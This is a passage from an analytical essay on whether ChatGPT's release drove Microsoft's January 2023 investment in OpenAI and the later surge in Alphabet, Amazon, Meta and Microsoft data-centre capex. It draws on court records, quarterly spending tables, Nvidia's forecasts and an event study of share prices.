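None of this bound Microsoft to invest. The judge's chronology contains no agreement between the companies from March 2021 until January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to the $10 billion. Microsoft had also promised computing capacity in 2019 and 2021, but it made its largest known promise in the January 2023 contract. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the British competition authority, this contract requires Microsoft to build a series of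 supercomputers and OpenAI to purchase them. The contract runs for about eight years.

So on 30 November 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a sum, probably had a draft of the terms, and had two older computing contracts. Microsoft could still have withdrawn or offered less.

### Nadella's "one-way door"

In April 2022 Nadella wrote to Microsoft executives, "I don't want to be IBM and have OpenAI be Microsoft," according to Digital Today, a Korean news site citing CNBC. IBM had built its personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, and let Microsoft keep the rights to it. Microsoft then sold its software to IBM's competitors and became the more important company. Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI* reports that Nadella told the court he had wanted to keep Microsoft from losing "its own self-sufficiency".

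GeekWire says Nadella sent the email as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more. But the sentence reporters quoted doesn't mention an amount, and GeekWire's earlier review of the court documents put the start of negotiations in the summer. The email is good evidence that Nadella took OpenAI very seriously in April, seven months before ChatGPT's release, but weaker evidence that anyone at Microsoft had settled on $10 billion by then.

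In his testimony, Nadella called the decision to invest in OpenAI a "one-way door", meaning one that is very hard to reverse. Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to do without the chips it gave to OpenAI. Teams without enough chips can't train competitive models, so Microsoft would have to buy the most important part of its future products from OpenAI, and it could not quickly rebuild what it had neglected. Nadella told the court that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and that he had therefore wanted it to have rights to the technology and to keep developing its own skills.

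The sources differ on when he first used the phrase. Oninvest places the argument about two supercomputers in his letters, which would make it evidence of what he thought at the time. GeekWire presents it as testimony, which would make it a defendant's recollection, given when he had good reason to stress how much Microsoft had risked. The contracts support the substance of the argument either way, because Microsoft had been building machines for OpenAI since 2019.

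If Nadella's description is right, Microsoft was already tied to OpenAI well before ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2022 it had committed $3 billion, given OpenAI scarce chips and built GitHub Copilot on an OpenAI model. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. If Microsoft had refused to invest again, OpenAI would have had to shrink or find another backer, possibly Amazon or Google, and Microsoft would have lost much of what it had paid for. This is a strong reason to think Microsoft would have invested a third time without ChatGPT.

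Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI could also have been a reason to stop investing. According to Nadella's deposition, Bill Gates had argued in 2019 that Microsoft should develop AI itself, and another $10 billion for OpenAI would make that harder. Cautious executives could have pointed to the economy as well, since Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts on 18 January 2023, five days before it announced the investment. The attention ChatGPT was getting must have made the spending easier to defend, even if Nadella had already decided on it.

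### The signature, the price and the other investors

OpenAI seems to have missed the $100 million revenue target by a wide margin. Its 2022 revenue was about $35 million, according to *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023). ChatGPT couldn't have added to that revenue, because it was free until February 2023. If the target was a real condition of the investment, Microsoft must have had a reason to drop it, and ChatGPT's popularity is an obvious candidate.

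But the companies were already in advanced talks in October, when Microsoft could presumably see that OpenAI would fall short of the $100 million target. More likely, Nadella and Scott used the target to push OpenAI towards selling products and never meant to abandon the company if it missed. It's also possible that the $100 million referred to an annual rate or a later date.

The companies announced the deal about three weeks after the target date in the investor documents, so ChatGPT didn't make it close ahead of schedule. The talks might have taken longer without ChatGPT, but negotiations of this size often overrun, and nothing in the dates suggests a rush. Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025) quotes the announcement as calling the deal a "multi-year, multi-billion-dollar investment". At first the public had only unnamed sources for the $10 billion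 figure, which the court order and the CMA later confirmed.

OpenAI's valuation shows no visible jump for ChatGPT to explain. Investors had valued the company at nearly $20 billion in a 2021 share sale, and the figure in January 2023 was $29 billion, but Semafor says that the later figure included the new investment. Subtracting Microsoft's $10 billion leaves $19 billion, slightly less than in 2021, though OpenAI did well to keep its value through the 2022 slump. The comparison is rough because Microsoft was buying a capped share of profits, not ordinary stock.

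The caps on Microsoft's return support the same conclusion. In January 2023, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo that put the return at $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire calls this a projection and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a goal. It is also the sum of the caps in the three contracts ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion). The $92 billion therefore seems to be what Microsoft could collect if OpenAI succeeded enormously, and it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT had changed the directors' expectations. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

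Both the 2021 and the 2023 contracts capped Microsoft's return at six times its investment. The 2023 cap also rises by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which makes it more generous to Microsoft. If ChatGPT had given OpenAI much more bargaining power, Microsoft would probably have accepted a lower cap. Either the companies had fixed the multiple before the release, or OpenAI needed computing power too badly to renegotiate it.

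ChatGPT probably mattered more to the venture capital firms than to Microsoft. Alongside Microsoft's investment, these firms were trying to buy shares from OpenAI's employees and early investors at a valuation of about $29 billion. Mathews and Kahn wrote that investors were "clamoring" to invest, even though they were demanding profits from other highly valued startups. No new money enters a company in such a sale, so the buyers were either counting on Microsoft's $10 billion or paying extra for ChatGPT's success. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft could invest $10B in OpenAI at $29B valuation* (2023) puts the share sale at more than $300 million, about 3 per cent of Microsoft's investment. Some of the best-known venture firms, including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, had already bought OpenAI shares in 2021.

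The release had a clearer effect on what OpenAI needed from Microsoft. In mid-January Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and told him that sooner was best. Altman's only reason to hurry was that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity". About two weeks later he wrote that ChatGPT had six million daily users, the most it could serve, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. GeekWire found these messages among the court documents, so they are better evidence than any outside estimate. They also suggest that many of the 13 million daily visitors in UBS's estimate never got to use ChatGPT.

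Microsoft had built OpenAI's earlier supercomputers mainly for training, but now OpenAI also needed a great many chips for inference. According to the CMA, the two companies had to sign additional computing agreements by 2024, although some of the reasons are omitted from the published decision. The January 2023 contract evidently didn't provide for all the computing OpenAI would want, as one would expect if the companies had largely designed it before ChatGPT.

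### The new Bing

Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Nadella used the launch to challenge Google, telling The Verge that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" of search and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

Microsoft had access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. Jordi Ribas, a senior executive on Bing, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous summer and that it was "game-changing". That model was GPT-4, and negotiations over the investment began that same summer. This early access explains Microsoft's willingness to invest $10 billion better than ChatGPT does, although Ribas was promoting a product when he wrote about it.

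Microsoft also risked less than Google by releasing a chatbot, because Bing had only a small share of the search market. Microsoft probably would have launched the new Bing at some point even without ChatGPT. But in October 2022, the OpenAI product it had publicly promised for Bing was the image generator DALL-E 2. By 10 January 2023, according to Bass, Microsoft was working to add ChatGPT.

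## Does the timing of data-centre spending fit?

The January 2023 contract committed Microsoft to building supercomputers for OpenAI, and Microsoft's capex began to rise that winter, while the other hyperscalers were cutting back. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent less in each of the first three quarters of 2023 than in the same quarter of 2022. Their combined spending passed its late-2022 level only in the last quarter of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

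A year's delay is normal for data centres, so the dip in spending doesn't rule out ChatGPT as the cause of the later rise. But many other things, including GPT-4, could also have influenced the companies during that year.

### Spending before the release

Capex had been climbing for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts the four companies' total at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020. Their annual reports for 2016 add up to about $31 billion, with roughly $10 billion at Alphabet, $8 billion each at Microsoft and Amazon, and $4.5 billion at Meta (then Facebook). *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the investment company Vanguard, gives $131 billion for 2021 and $159 billion for 2022. Vanguard doesn't name the companies it counts, but they are probably the same four, since its 2020 total of $97 billion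 is close to Voronoi's.

Amazon accounts for more than 40% of the increase in capex between 2016 and 2022. Its capex reached about $64 billion in 2022, and much of that went to the warehouses and delivery network it expanded during the pandemic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, added only $27.8 billion of property and equipment that year, according to GeekWire.

Meta's increase had more to do with AI. It raised its capex by two-thirds, from $19.2 billion in 2021 to $32.0 billion in 2022, and nearly all of that rise came before ChatGPT's release. TikTok was winning users by showing them short videos from strangers. To compete, Meta had to pick videos for each person from an enormous pool. Previously, it had mainly ranked posts from friends and accounts people followed. It used large neural networks to pick the videos, and these run on the same kinds of chips as language models.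 When Meta (2023) reported its results for 2022, Zuckerberg named progress on the company's "AI discovery engine" and on Reels, its short videos, as major drivers of engagement. So at least one hyperscaler was already spending heavily on AI in 2022, though to users that AI had little in common with a chatbot.

### Spending by quarter, 2022 to 2024

The table gives capex in billions of dollars, as each company reported it to investors. Microsoft's figures include finance leases, under which a company takes possession of equipment and pays for it over several years. For such leases, Meta's figures include only the principal it repaid. Amazon's and Alphabet's figures are cash purchases of property and equipment. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so the table uses calendar quarters throughout.

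| Period | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| Q2 2022 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| Q3 2022 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 39.8 |
| Q4 2022 | 16.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 40.2 |
| **2022** | **63.6** | **31.5** | **28.4** | **32.0** | **155.6** |
| Q1 2023 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 35.4 |
| Q2 2023 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 35.4 |
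| Q3 2023 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 38.5 |
| Q4 2023 | 14.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 45.0 |
| **2023** | **52.7** | **32.3** | **41.2** | **28.1** | **154.3** |
| Q1 2024 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 47.7 |
| Q2 2024 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 58.3 |
| Q3 2024 | 22.6 | 13.1 | 20.0 | 9.2 | 64.9 |
| Q4 2024 | 27.8 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 14.8 | 79.6 |
| **2024** | **83.0** | **52.5** | **75.6** | **39.2** | **250.4** |

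Microsoft's spending turned upward in the first quarter of 2023 and passed its earlier peak in the second. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), an annual review by the independent analyst Charles Fitzgerald, says that Microsoft got a head start by hosting ChatGPT and "probably stomped on the accelerator in late 2022". This is a guess about an internal decision, but it fits the spending figures and Altman's complaint in January that OpenAI was out of capacity. By early 2024 Microsoft was spending more than 22 per cent of its revenue on capex, compared with 15 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in June 2023 and 5 per cent a decade earlier, according to GeekWire.

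Alphabet's capex was lowest in the first quarter of 2023, the quarter after the code red. It then rose slowly until the last quarter, when it jumped to $11.0 billion, 45 per cent more than a year before. This pattern isn't visible in the annual figures in Alphabet (2024), which rose by less than $1 billion. Office purchases in New York and London had raised capex in the first quarter of 2022, which makes the fall in early 2023 look larger than it was.

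Amazon's spending reached its low in the second quarter of 2023 and didn't exceed its 2022 peak until the second quarter of 2024. Warehouses alone don't explain the drop, because AWS's additions to property and equipment also fell, from $27.8 billion in 2022 to $24.8 billion in 2023, before more than doubling in 2024. Platformonomics calls the 2023 decline the first ever for AWS. Fitzgerald thinks AWS had trouble increasing its AI spending that year and had to get used to dealing with Nvidia, a supplier with unusual power over its customers.

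Meta's capex took the longest to recover. It also reached its low in the second quarter of 2023, but it didn't pass its 2022 peak until the last quarter of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

Growth in Microsoft's capex makes the four companies' combined dip look shallow. The other three together cut their capex by 26 per cent between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, and by the end of 2023 they had only just returned to their level when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it makes little sense to talk about record spending by those three in 2023. Reports of records came later. Sherwood News' *Tech companies had a record-breaking $44B spending spree thanks to AI* covered a quarter, apparently the first of 2024, in which the four spent more than $44 billion.

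### Why Meta cut its plans after ChatGPT

Meta's spending is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the release set off a rush to build. Before ChatGPT, Meta expected to spend $34 billion to $37 billion in 2023. On 1 February 2023, nine weeks after the release, it lowered this to $30 billion to $33 billion, and it ended up spending $28.1 billion. Zuckerberg called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency". In the last quarter of 2022, Meta had also cancelled several data-centre projects and recorded a $1.3 billion charge for them.

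Part of the cut may have been a result of AI. Meta said it was switching to a new data-centre design that was cheaper and could run both AI and other work. A company that abandons half-finished buildings for ones that suit AI chips will spend less for a year and more afterwards, which is roughly what Meta did. But Meta made this change in the same quarter as ChatGPT's release, and the four weeks left in that quarter were too few to redesign a data centre in response. Meta was presumably responding to what it already knew about its recommendation systems, and to shareholders who thought it was spending too much.

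Meta had a strong AI laboratory and a new product group for generative AI by the end of February. If it still reduced its capex plan that month, wanting to compete with ChatGPT did not immediately make it want more data centres.

### From a decision to recorded capex

Several steps separate an executive's decision from the number in the accounts, and they take different amounts of time.

Chips are the quickest part to add, because a company can put new servers into an existing data centre that has enough power and cooling. But Nvidia has to order the chips from its manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and in 2023 buyers of Nvidia's best chips often waited six months or more. A new building takes much longer, partly because of permits and the wait for a grid connection. Platformonomics says that the capex of 2024 had "been in process for years", and that nobody can reach the largest companies' level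 of spending overnight.

Accounting adds a further delay. Cash capex rises when a company pays its suppliers, which can be some time after the equipment arrives. At the end of 2023 Meta owed $4.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $3.3 billion a year earlier, according to Meta (2024). A finance lease is recorded in full when the company takes possession of the equipment, so a large one can make a single quarter look like a change of strategy.

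If ChatGPT's release led executives to want more AI capacity, we should expect spending to rise modestly after two to four quarters, as the chips arrived, and much more after about two years, as the buildings were finished. The four companies' total spending was higher by the end of 2023 than a year earlier, and according to Vanguard's figures it grew by 56 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025.

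Delays also explain the dip. The companies had decided on much of their early 2023 spending in 2021 and 2022, and some of those decisions were to cut back because of the slump. It's easier to cancel a project than to start one, so spending responds sooner to bad news than to good news. Meta lowered its forecast again in July 2023, saying this was partly because late projects and deliveries had pushed some spending into 2024.

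Capex data can't distinguish an effect of ChatGPT from an effect of GPT-4, because the two releases were three and a half months apart and the lag between a decision to spend and the spending itself varies by more than that. A rise that begins between mid-2023 and early 2024 fits a decision in March or April 2023 about as well as one in December 2022.

### What executives told investors

Company statements are a better, though imperfect, guide to motives. Microsoft was the first to link higher capex to the new AI products. In April 2023 Amy Hood told investors to expect a material increase in capex the following quarter because of AI infrastructure for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Capex then rose from $7.8 billion to $10.7 billion.

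The other three companies were more restrained. In February 2023 Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, said capex for the year would be about the same as in 2022, with more going to servers and data centres and less to offices. In April Meta kept its reduced capex range and said it was building AI capacity for advertising, Facebook's feed and Reels, and adding capacity for generative AI. In August Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, told investors that the company's total capex would fall. Amazon was spending less on warehouses and transport and more on AWS, partly for generative AI and large language models.

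Porat and Olsavsky were describing how their companies moved money towards AI while their budgets were flat or shrinking, before total spending rose.

The tone had changed by early 2024. On earnings calls for the last quarter of 2023, executives at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all stressed that capex would keep increasing and that much of it would go on AI infrastructure, according to S&P Global. Meta raised the top of its 2024 capex range by $2 billion to $37 billion, citing its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it would need for research and products. It then spent $39.2 billion. Olsavsky said Amazon expected its capex to rise "meaningfully" from 2023, primarily to support generative AI, Campaign India reported. That October, after investors had complained about the cost, the four companies planned to spend even more, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quoted Jassy calling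 AI "maybe once-in-a-lifetime".

A company eager to please shareholders could describe an ordinary cloud server as AI infrastructure if a customer might use it for AI. When Amazon claimed that the "vast majority" of a capex budget of about $100 billion was for AI in AWS, Platformonomics said this was certainly an exaggeration, unless Amazon was defining AI extremely broadly. AWS had more than $100 billion in revenue, and most of that business still needed ordinary servers, storage and network switches.

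Even taken at face value, the statements are mostly about generative AI as a whole. They support the claim that generative AI changed executives' plans between late 2022 and early 2024. Only Microsoft's spending has a direct operational link to ChatGPT, since Microsoft had to supply the machines that ChatGPT ran on.

### Nvidia's forecast of May 2023

The first big sign of new demand came from Nvidia, which sold the chips. On 24 May 2023 it forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for the quarter ending in July, about half as much again as the $7.19 billion it had just reported for the previous quarter (NVIDIA, 2023). The reported figure was 13 per cent lower than a year earlier because sales of chips for video games had fallen by 38 per cent. Analysts had expected revenue to stay flat in the July quarter, at $7.17 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia data center revenue, outlook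 strong due to AI infrastructure boom*. Actual revenue for that quarter was $13.5 billion.

Nvidia attributed the forecast to a "steep increase in demand related to generative AI and large language models", in a statement quoted in CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*. CRN credited ChatGPT with starting the generative AI frenzy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said companies were racing to put generative AI into every product.

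The timing fits ChatGPT quite well. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to April was a record $4.28 billion, but the large increase was still to come. Analysts had expected only $6.53 billion of total revenue for that quarter, so Nvidia's customers were already buying more than expected by the spring. Most of the orders behind Nvidia's forecast probably came between January and May, when Google, Microsoft, Baidu and others were announcing their chatbots.

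But total capex at the hyperscalers was flat. The four companies spent $35.4 billion in each of the first two quarters of 2023, while Nvidia was preparing to sell $3.8 billion more in a single quarter. Microsoft's increase of $2.9 billion could account for some of Nvidia's extra sales. Smaller cloud companies, AI startups and Chinese firms, which aren't in the total, also bought the chips. Companies probably bought the rest with money they would otherwise have spent on ordinary servers. Huang predicted this shift when he said that a trillion dollars' worth of data-centre equipment would move from general-purpose to accelerated computing.

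Total capex is a late indicator of the AI boom because spending on chips can replace other spending. A company that orders $1 billion of GPUs and cancels $1 billion of warehouses has joined the boom, but its total capex hasn't changed. This evidence suggests that the boom in chips began in the first half of 2023, two or three quarters before the boom in total spending.

### Orders that predate ChatGPT

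Some large purchases of AI chips came before the release. In January 2022 Meta announced a research supercomputer that it planned to expand to 16,000 Nvidia GPUs by the middle of the year. On 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to build a cloud supercomputer with tens of thousands of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The H100 was in high demand in 2023.

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta ordered its H100s after running short of the GPUs it needed to train recommendation models for Reels. He said he didn't want that to happen again, so at some point in 2022 Meta decided to order enough for Reels and then double the amount in case something else needed them. He was speaking after the order had turned out very well, but he admitted that he hadn't known what the other use would be, and the large rise in Meta's 2022 capex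 supports the rest of his account.

These orders would have raised Nvidia's sales in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot, but they can't explain the surprise in May. Nvidia knew in February what its customers had ordered in 2022 and would have included those deliveries in its plans. The change between February and May must have come mostly from new orders, or from old customers asking for more.

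### Extending the old trend

The simplest way to estimate how far spending exceeded its earlier path is to extend the growth rate from before the release. The total grew from $31 billion in 2016 to $159 billion in 2022. Assuming a constant yearly rate g, 31 × (1 + g)⁶ = 159, so g is about 31 per cent. Voronoi's figure for 2015 gives the same rate. The next table applies this rate to the years after 2022 and compares the results with Vanguard's totals, in billions of dollars.

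| Year | Old trend | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 208 | 154 | −54 |
| 2024 | 273 | 241 | −32 |
| 2025 | 357 | 416 | +59 |

The four companies spent less than the old trend implies in both 2023 and 2024 and overtook it only in 2025, later than most accounts of the boom suggest. The Financial Times put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, which is $53 billion above the trend. Over the three years they spent $811 billion, slightly less than the $838 billion that the trend implies.

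Other published totals would change the answer. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* (2026), using Bloomberg's data, gives $360 billion for the same four companies in 2025, almost exactly on the old trend. The total seems low mainly because it includes only $65 billion for Microsoft, while Platformonomics counted $75.6 billion for Microsoft in 2024. Microsoft made no such cut in 2025. The lower figure is most likely its cash capex for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, without leases, so it leaves out the second half of the year and a good deal of equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives a higher total for 2025, nearly half a trillion dollars, because the research institute adds Oracle and counts new finance leases for every company.

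The 31 per cent growth rate is probably not a sensible one to extend. The years from 2016 to 2022 include the pandemic, when Amazon roughly doubled its delivery network, and no company can increase its capex by nearly a third every year while its revenue grows by a tenth. Alphabet's revenue rose by 10 per cent in 2022 and Meta's fell by 1 per cent. Judging by what the companies told investors that winter, they expected capex to be flat or slightly lower in 2023.

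If capex had grown by 10 per cent a year after 2022, it would have reached about $212 billion in 2025, almost $200 billion below the Financial Times' figure. If it had stayed flat, the gap would be about $250 billion. The choice of baseline therefore matters far more than any disagreement about leases. The flat or slow baseline seems more realistic for 2023 because it matches the companies' plans, but they made those plans during a slump, and some recovery by 2025 was likely in any case.

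Whichever baseline one picks, the gap measures the whole boom. It includes spending that ChatGPT's release caused, but also spending due to GPT-4, the open models that spread after LLaMA, better chips, and everything that AI companies built and sold over the next three years. It also includes higher prices. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would rise from 64.6 to 68.6 per cent in one quarter, so part of the extra money became Nvidia's profit and bought no additional computing power. To find ChatGPT's share, one would have to know how the other causes would have developed without it, which cannot be observed.

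The gap can also understate AI spending, because it leaves out AI chips that companies bought in place of other things and computing that they rent. Platformonomics points out that Microsoft was paying billions of dollars to smaller GPU companies such as CoreWeave, and that these payments count as operating costs.

### Why spending was still doubling in 2026

Spending has since risen far above the old trend. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the four companies planned to spend about $650 billion that year. The old trend would have given about $470 billion. They spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter (Goldman, 2026). *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026) found from company filings that the four companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion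 in the third quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) calculates that these five companies' capex came to 2.3 per cent of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33 per cent in 2025.

ChatGPT's release can't directly explain why data-centre spending more than doubled between the third and fourth years after it, because executives had by then known for years that people liked chatbots. They needed a newer reason to increase spending that much, and there are four obvious candidates.

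The earliest alternative trigger is GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI dates the boom from that release, and its analysis of the growth since then is the most careful. It adds up cash purchases and new finance leases from the five companies' filings and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The slope corresponds to growth of 72 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 66 to 78 per cent, so spending doubled about every fifteen months. The starting date doesn't show that GPT-4 caused the growth. But GPT-4 did give executives evidence, which ChatGPT had not, that a larger training run produced a noticeably better model. A company needs to believe that before it builds a bigger data centre, and also that there is demand, which ChatGPT had already shown.

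Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, so each answer takes more computing. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. By then the four companies' quarterly capex was already more than 60 per cent above its late-2022 level, so reasoning models can't have started the rise. They may have helped to sustain it in 2025, when some investors were wondering whether training ever larger models still paid off.

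Agents are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault, and they need far more computing than conversation does. Understanding AI reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounted for 63.3 per cent of the tokens (pieces of words that a model reads or writes) used by OpenAI's business customers in July 2026, though only 17.3 per cent of business users had used it. Codex users must therefore have used, on average, at least eight times as many tokens as other business users. In June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

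Revenue is the most important of the four for 2026, because a company can use it to judge whether its last round of spending was a mistake. In 2023 AI revenue was small, and the companies were betting that it would grow. By the second quarter of 2025, Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* estimated that generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter to the revenue of the large cloud and internet companies. Understanding AI puts the industry's AI revenue at an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. Anthropic's alone rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $81 billion.

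Figures like these include some double counting. As The Decoder notes, large technology companies invest billions in startups such as OpenAI, which then spend the money on cloud services from the same companies. That revenue then helps to justify the next data centre. It's hard to say how much of the growth is circular. But much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for coding tools and have no obligation to support Amazon's or Google's finances.

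Revenue matters more now because the companies can no longer pay for all their spending from profits. In the third quarter of 2026 the five spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its capex. PYMNTS Intelligence also cites a Bank of America survey from that November in which only 16 per cent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, so shareholder pressure hardly explains why executives went ahead.

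Spending growth also sped up during 2026, which suggests recent causes. Epoch AI found that capex in the first quarter was in line with its fitted trend, which implied about $770 billion for the five companies over the year. Third-quarter capex was 118 per cent higher than a year before, well above the trend's 72 per cent. In the same year, agents spread and Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold.

ChatGPT still contributes to this spending through what grew out of it. More than 1.2 billion people use it every week, around 100 million of them pay for it, and OpenAI has become one of the largest buyers of computing in the world. Day and Bang write that all four companies' plans rest on the premise that ChatGPT and rival tools will become more important at work and at home. In early 2023 that premise was a guess based on a few months of traffic, and it changed what the companies bought but not how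 much they spent. They needed customers to justify spending $230 billion in a quarter, and most of those customers arrived later, for products that didn't exist in 2022.

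## What do share prices and startup funding show?

Share prices can react much sooner than capex. A company may take two years to turn a decision into a finished data centre, but an investor who thinks ChatGPT will make a company more profitable can buy its shares the same day. In the two weeks after the release, investors bid up the shares of companies whose employees could use a chatbot at work. Nvidia's lasting rise began later, and private funding for AI as a whole kept falling through 2023.

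### How an event study works

An event study measures how far share prices moved around a dated event, beyond what one would expect from the market as a whole. The researcher first estimates from earlier prices how strongly a share follows the market. If it usually rises by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent, its "beta" is 1.2. On a day when the market gains 1 per cent, the share's expected return is then 1.2 per cent. If it actually gains 2 per cent, the other 0.8 per cent is its abnormal return:

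abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over an event window, the days when investors were probably absorbing the news. Investors may not have understood the news by the end of a short window, while returns over a long window also reflect other news.

A single company's abnormal return is weak evidence, because a lawsuit or a sales report could explain it. Researchers therefore compare many companies that the event should affect strongly with many that it should hardly affect. This comparison cancels out news that moves both groups equally. It also cancels out any effect of the event on shares in general, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the whole market more valuable.

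Event studies only work for surprises, since investors act on expected news before it arrives. ChatGPT's release suits the method because even OpenAI's staff didn't expect the demand.

### Which companies gained

The main event study of the release, *Generative AI and Firm Values*, ranked companies by how much of their employees' work a chatbot could speed up, whether or not the companies sold AI. It came out as a working paper in May 2023 (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), and a fuller version followed in March 2024 (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024).

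O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists 19,265 tasks across 923 occupations. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo score each task. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if additional software built on such models could do so, and 0 otherwise. About 14 per cent of tasks scored 1 and another 22 per cent scored 0.5.

An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. A company's exposure is the average for its occupations, weighted by the share of its employees in each. If 60 per cent of employees work in occupations that score 0.5 and the rest in occupations that score 0.1, the company scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. That is close to the average of 0.35 for the 2,518 listed companies in the study. Among the largest companies, IBM and Intuit scored high, while Starbucks, Walmart and UPS scored low. The staffing data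 came from profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites as of March 2022, so ChatGPT's release can't have influenced it.

The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the most exposed group with the least exposed from 30 November to 14 December 2022. After adjustment for the market, the most exposed group's shares returned 0.44 per cent a day more, or almost 5 per cent over the eleven trading days. The researchers chose a two-week window because Twitter users were still mentioning ChatGPT about 50,000 times a day at the end of it. Windows of one and three weeks gave similar results.

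Eisfeldt and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- They looked for the same gap just before and just after the window, and found no significant difference between the two groups.
- They adjusted for four more factors that tend to move share prices, including company size and profitability. The gap shrank to 0.35 per cent a day but remained significant.
- They compared companies only with others in the same industry, and separately left out the technology sector. The gap was about as large in both cases.
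- They controlled for whether a company sold AI-related products. Before this, a company one standard deviation more exposed than another gained 1.7 percentage points more over the window. Afterwards it gained 1.4 points more.

The effect varied by industry. In the May 2023 version, exposure made no significant difference in construction or mining, where chatbots have few uses, and in real estate the more exposed companies did worse. Part of the overall gap came from the least exposed companies losing value relative to the market.

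### How reliable is the result?

The window opened on a day when other news may also have moved share prices. On the afternoon of 30 November, Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said the Fed might soon slow its interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained about 3 per cent. Companies that employ many programmers and analysts may benefit more from lower rates than restaurants and shops do. The adjustments for the market and for company characteristics should remove much of this difference, but probably not all of it.

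Whelan (2025), discussing *Generative AI and Firm Values* at a conference in Hong Kong, raised the broader problem that a share price can rise either because investors expect higher profits or because they discount future profits less heavily. He recommended testing the same portfolio on more events and looking directly at analysts' forecasts. The paper's 2024 version does report that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies, which makes it less likely that interest rates explain the whole gap.

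Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”*, was more worried about the exposure scores. *Generative AI and Firm Values* argues that exposed companies gained because they could replace staff with cheaper software. But it scores tasks by whether ChatGPT halves the time they take, which may mostly pick out tasks that software could take over, so the method could favour that conclusion. Dessaint also calculated from the paper's estimates that companies would have lost value if a chatbot could help only with their employees' secondary tasks, a result he found hard to understand. These are good reasons to doubt the paper's explanation of the gap, but the gap doesn't depend on that explanation.

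Dessaint suggested using a country without ChatGPT as a control. China could be one, but investors there could read about ChatGPT as easily as investors elsewhere.

Investors also kept revising their views after mid-December. In the May 2023 version, the gap between the most and least exposed companies had grown to more than 9 per cent by the end of March. Much of the further rise came in early March, shortly before GPT-4's release. The researchers couldn't run the same test on GPT-4 because people already knew it was coming. Schubert (2026), in *Research Spotlight 2*, described the same pattern to a Federal Reserve conference, with no movement before ChatGPT, a jump when it came out, and another with GPT-4.

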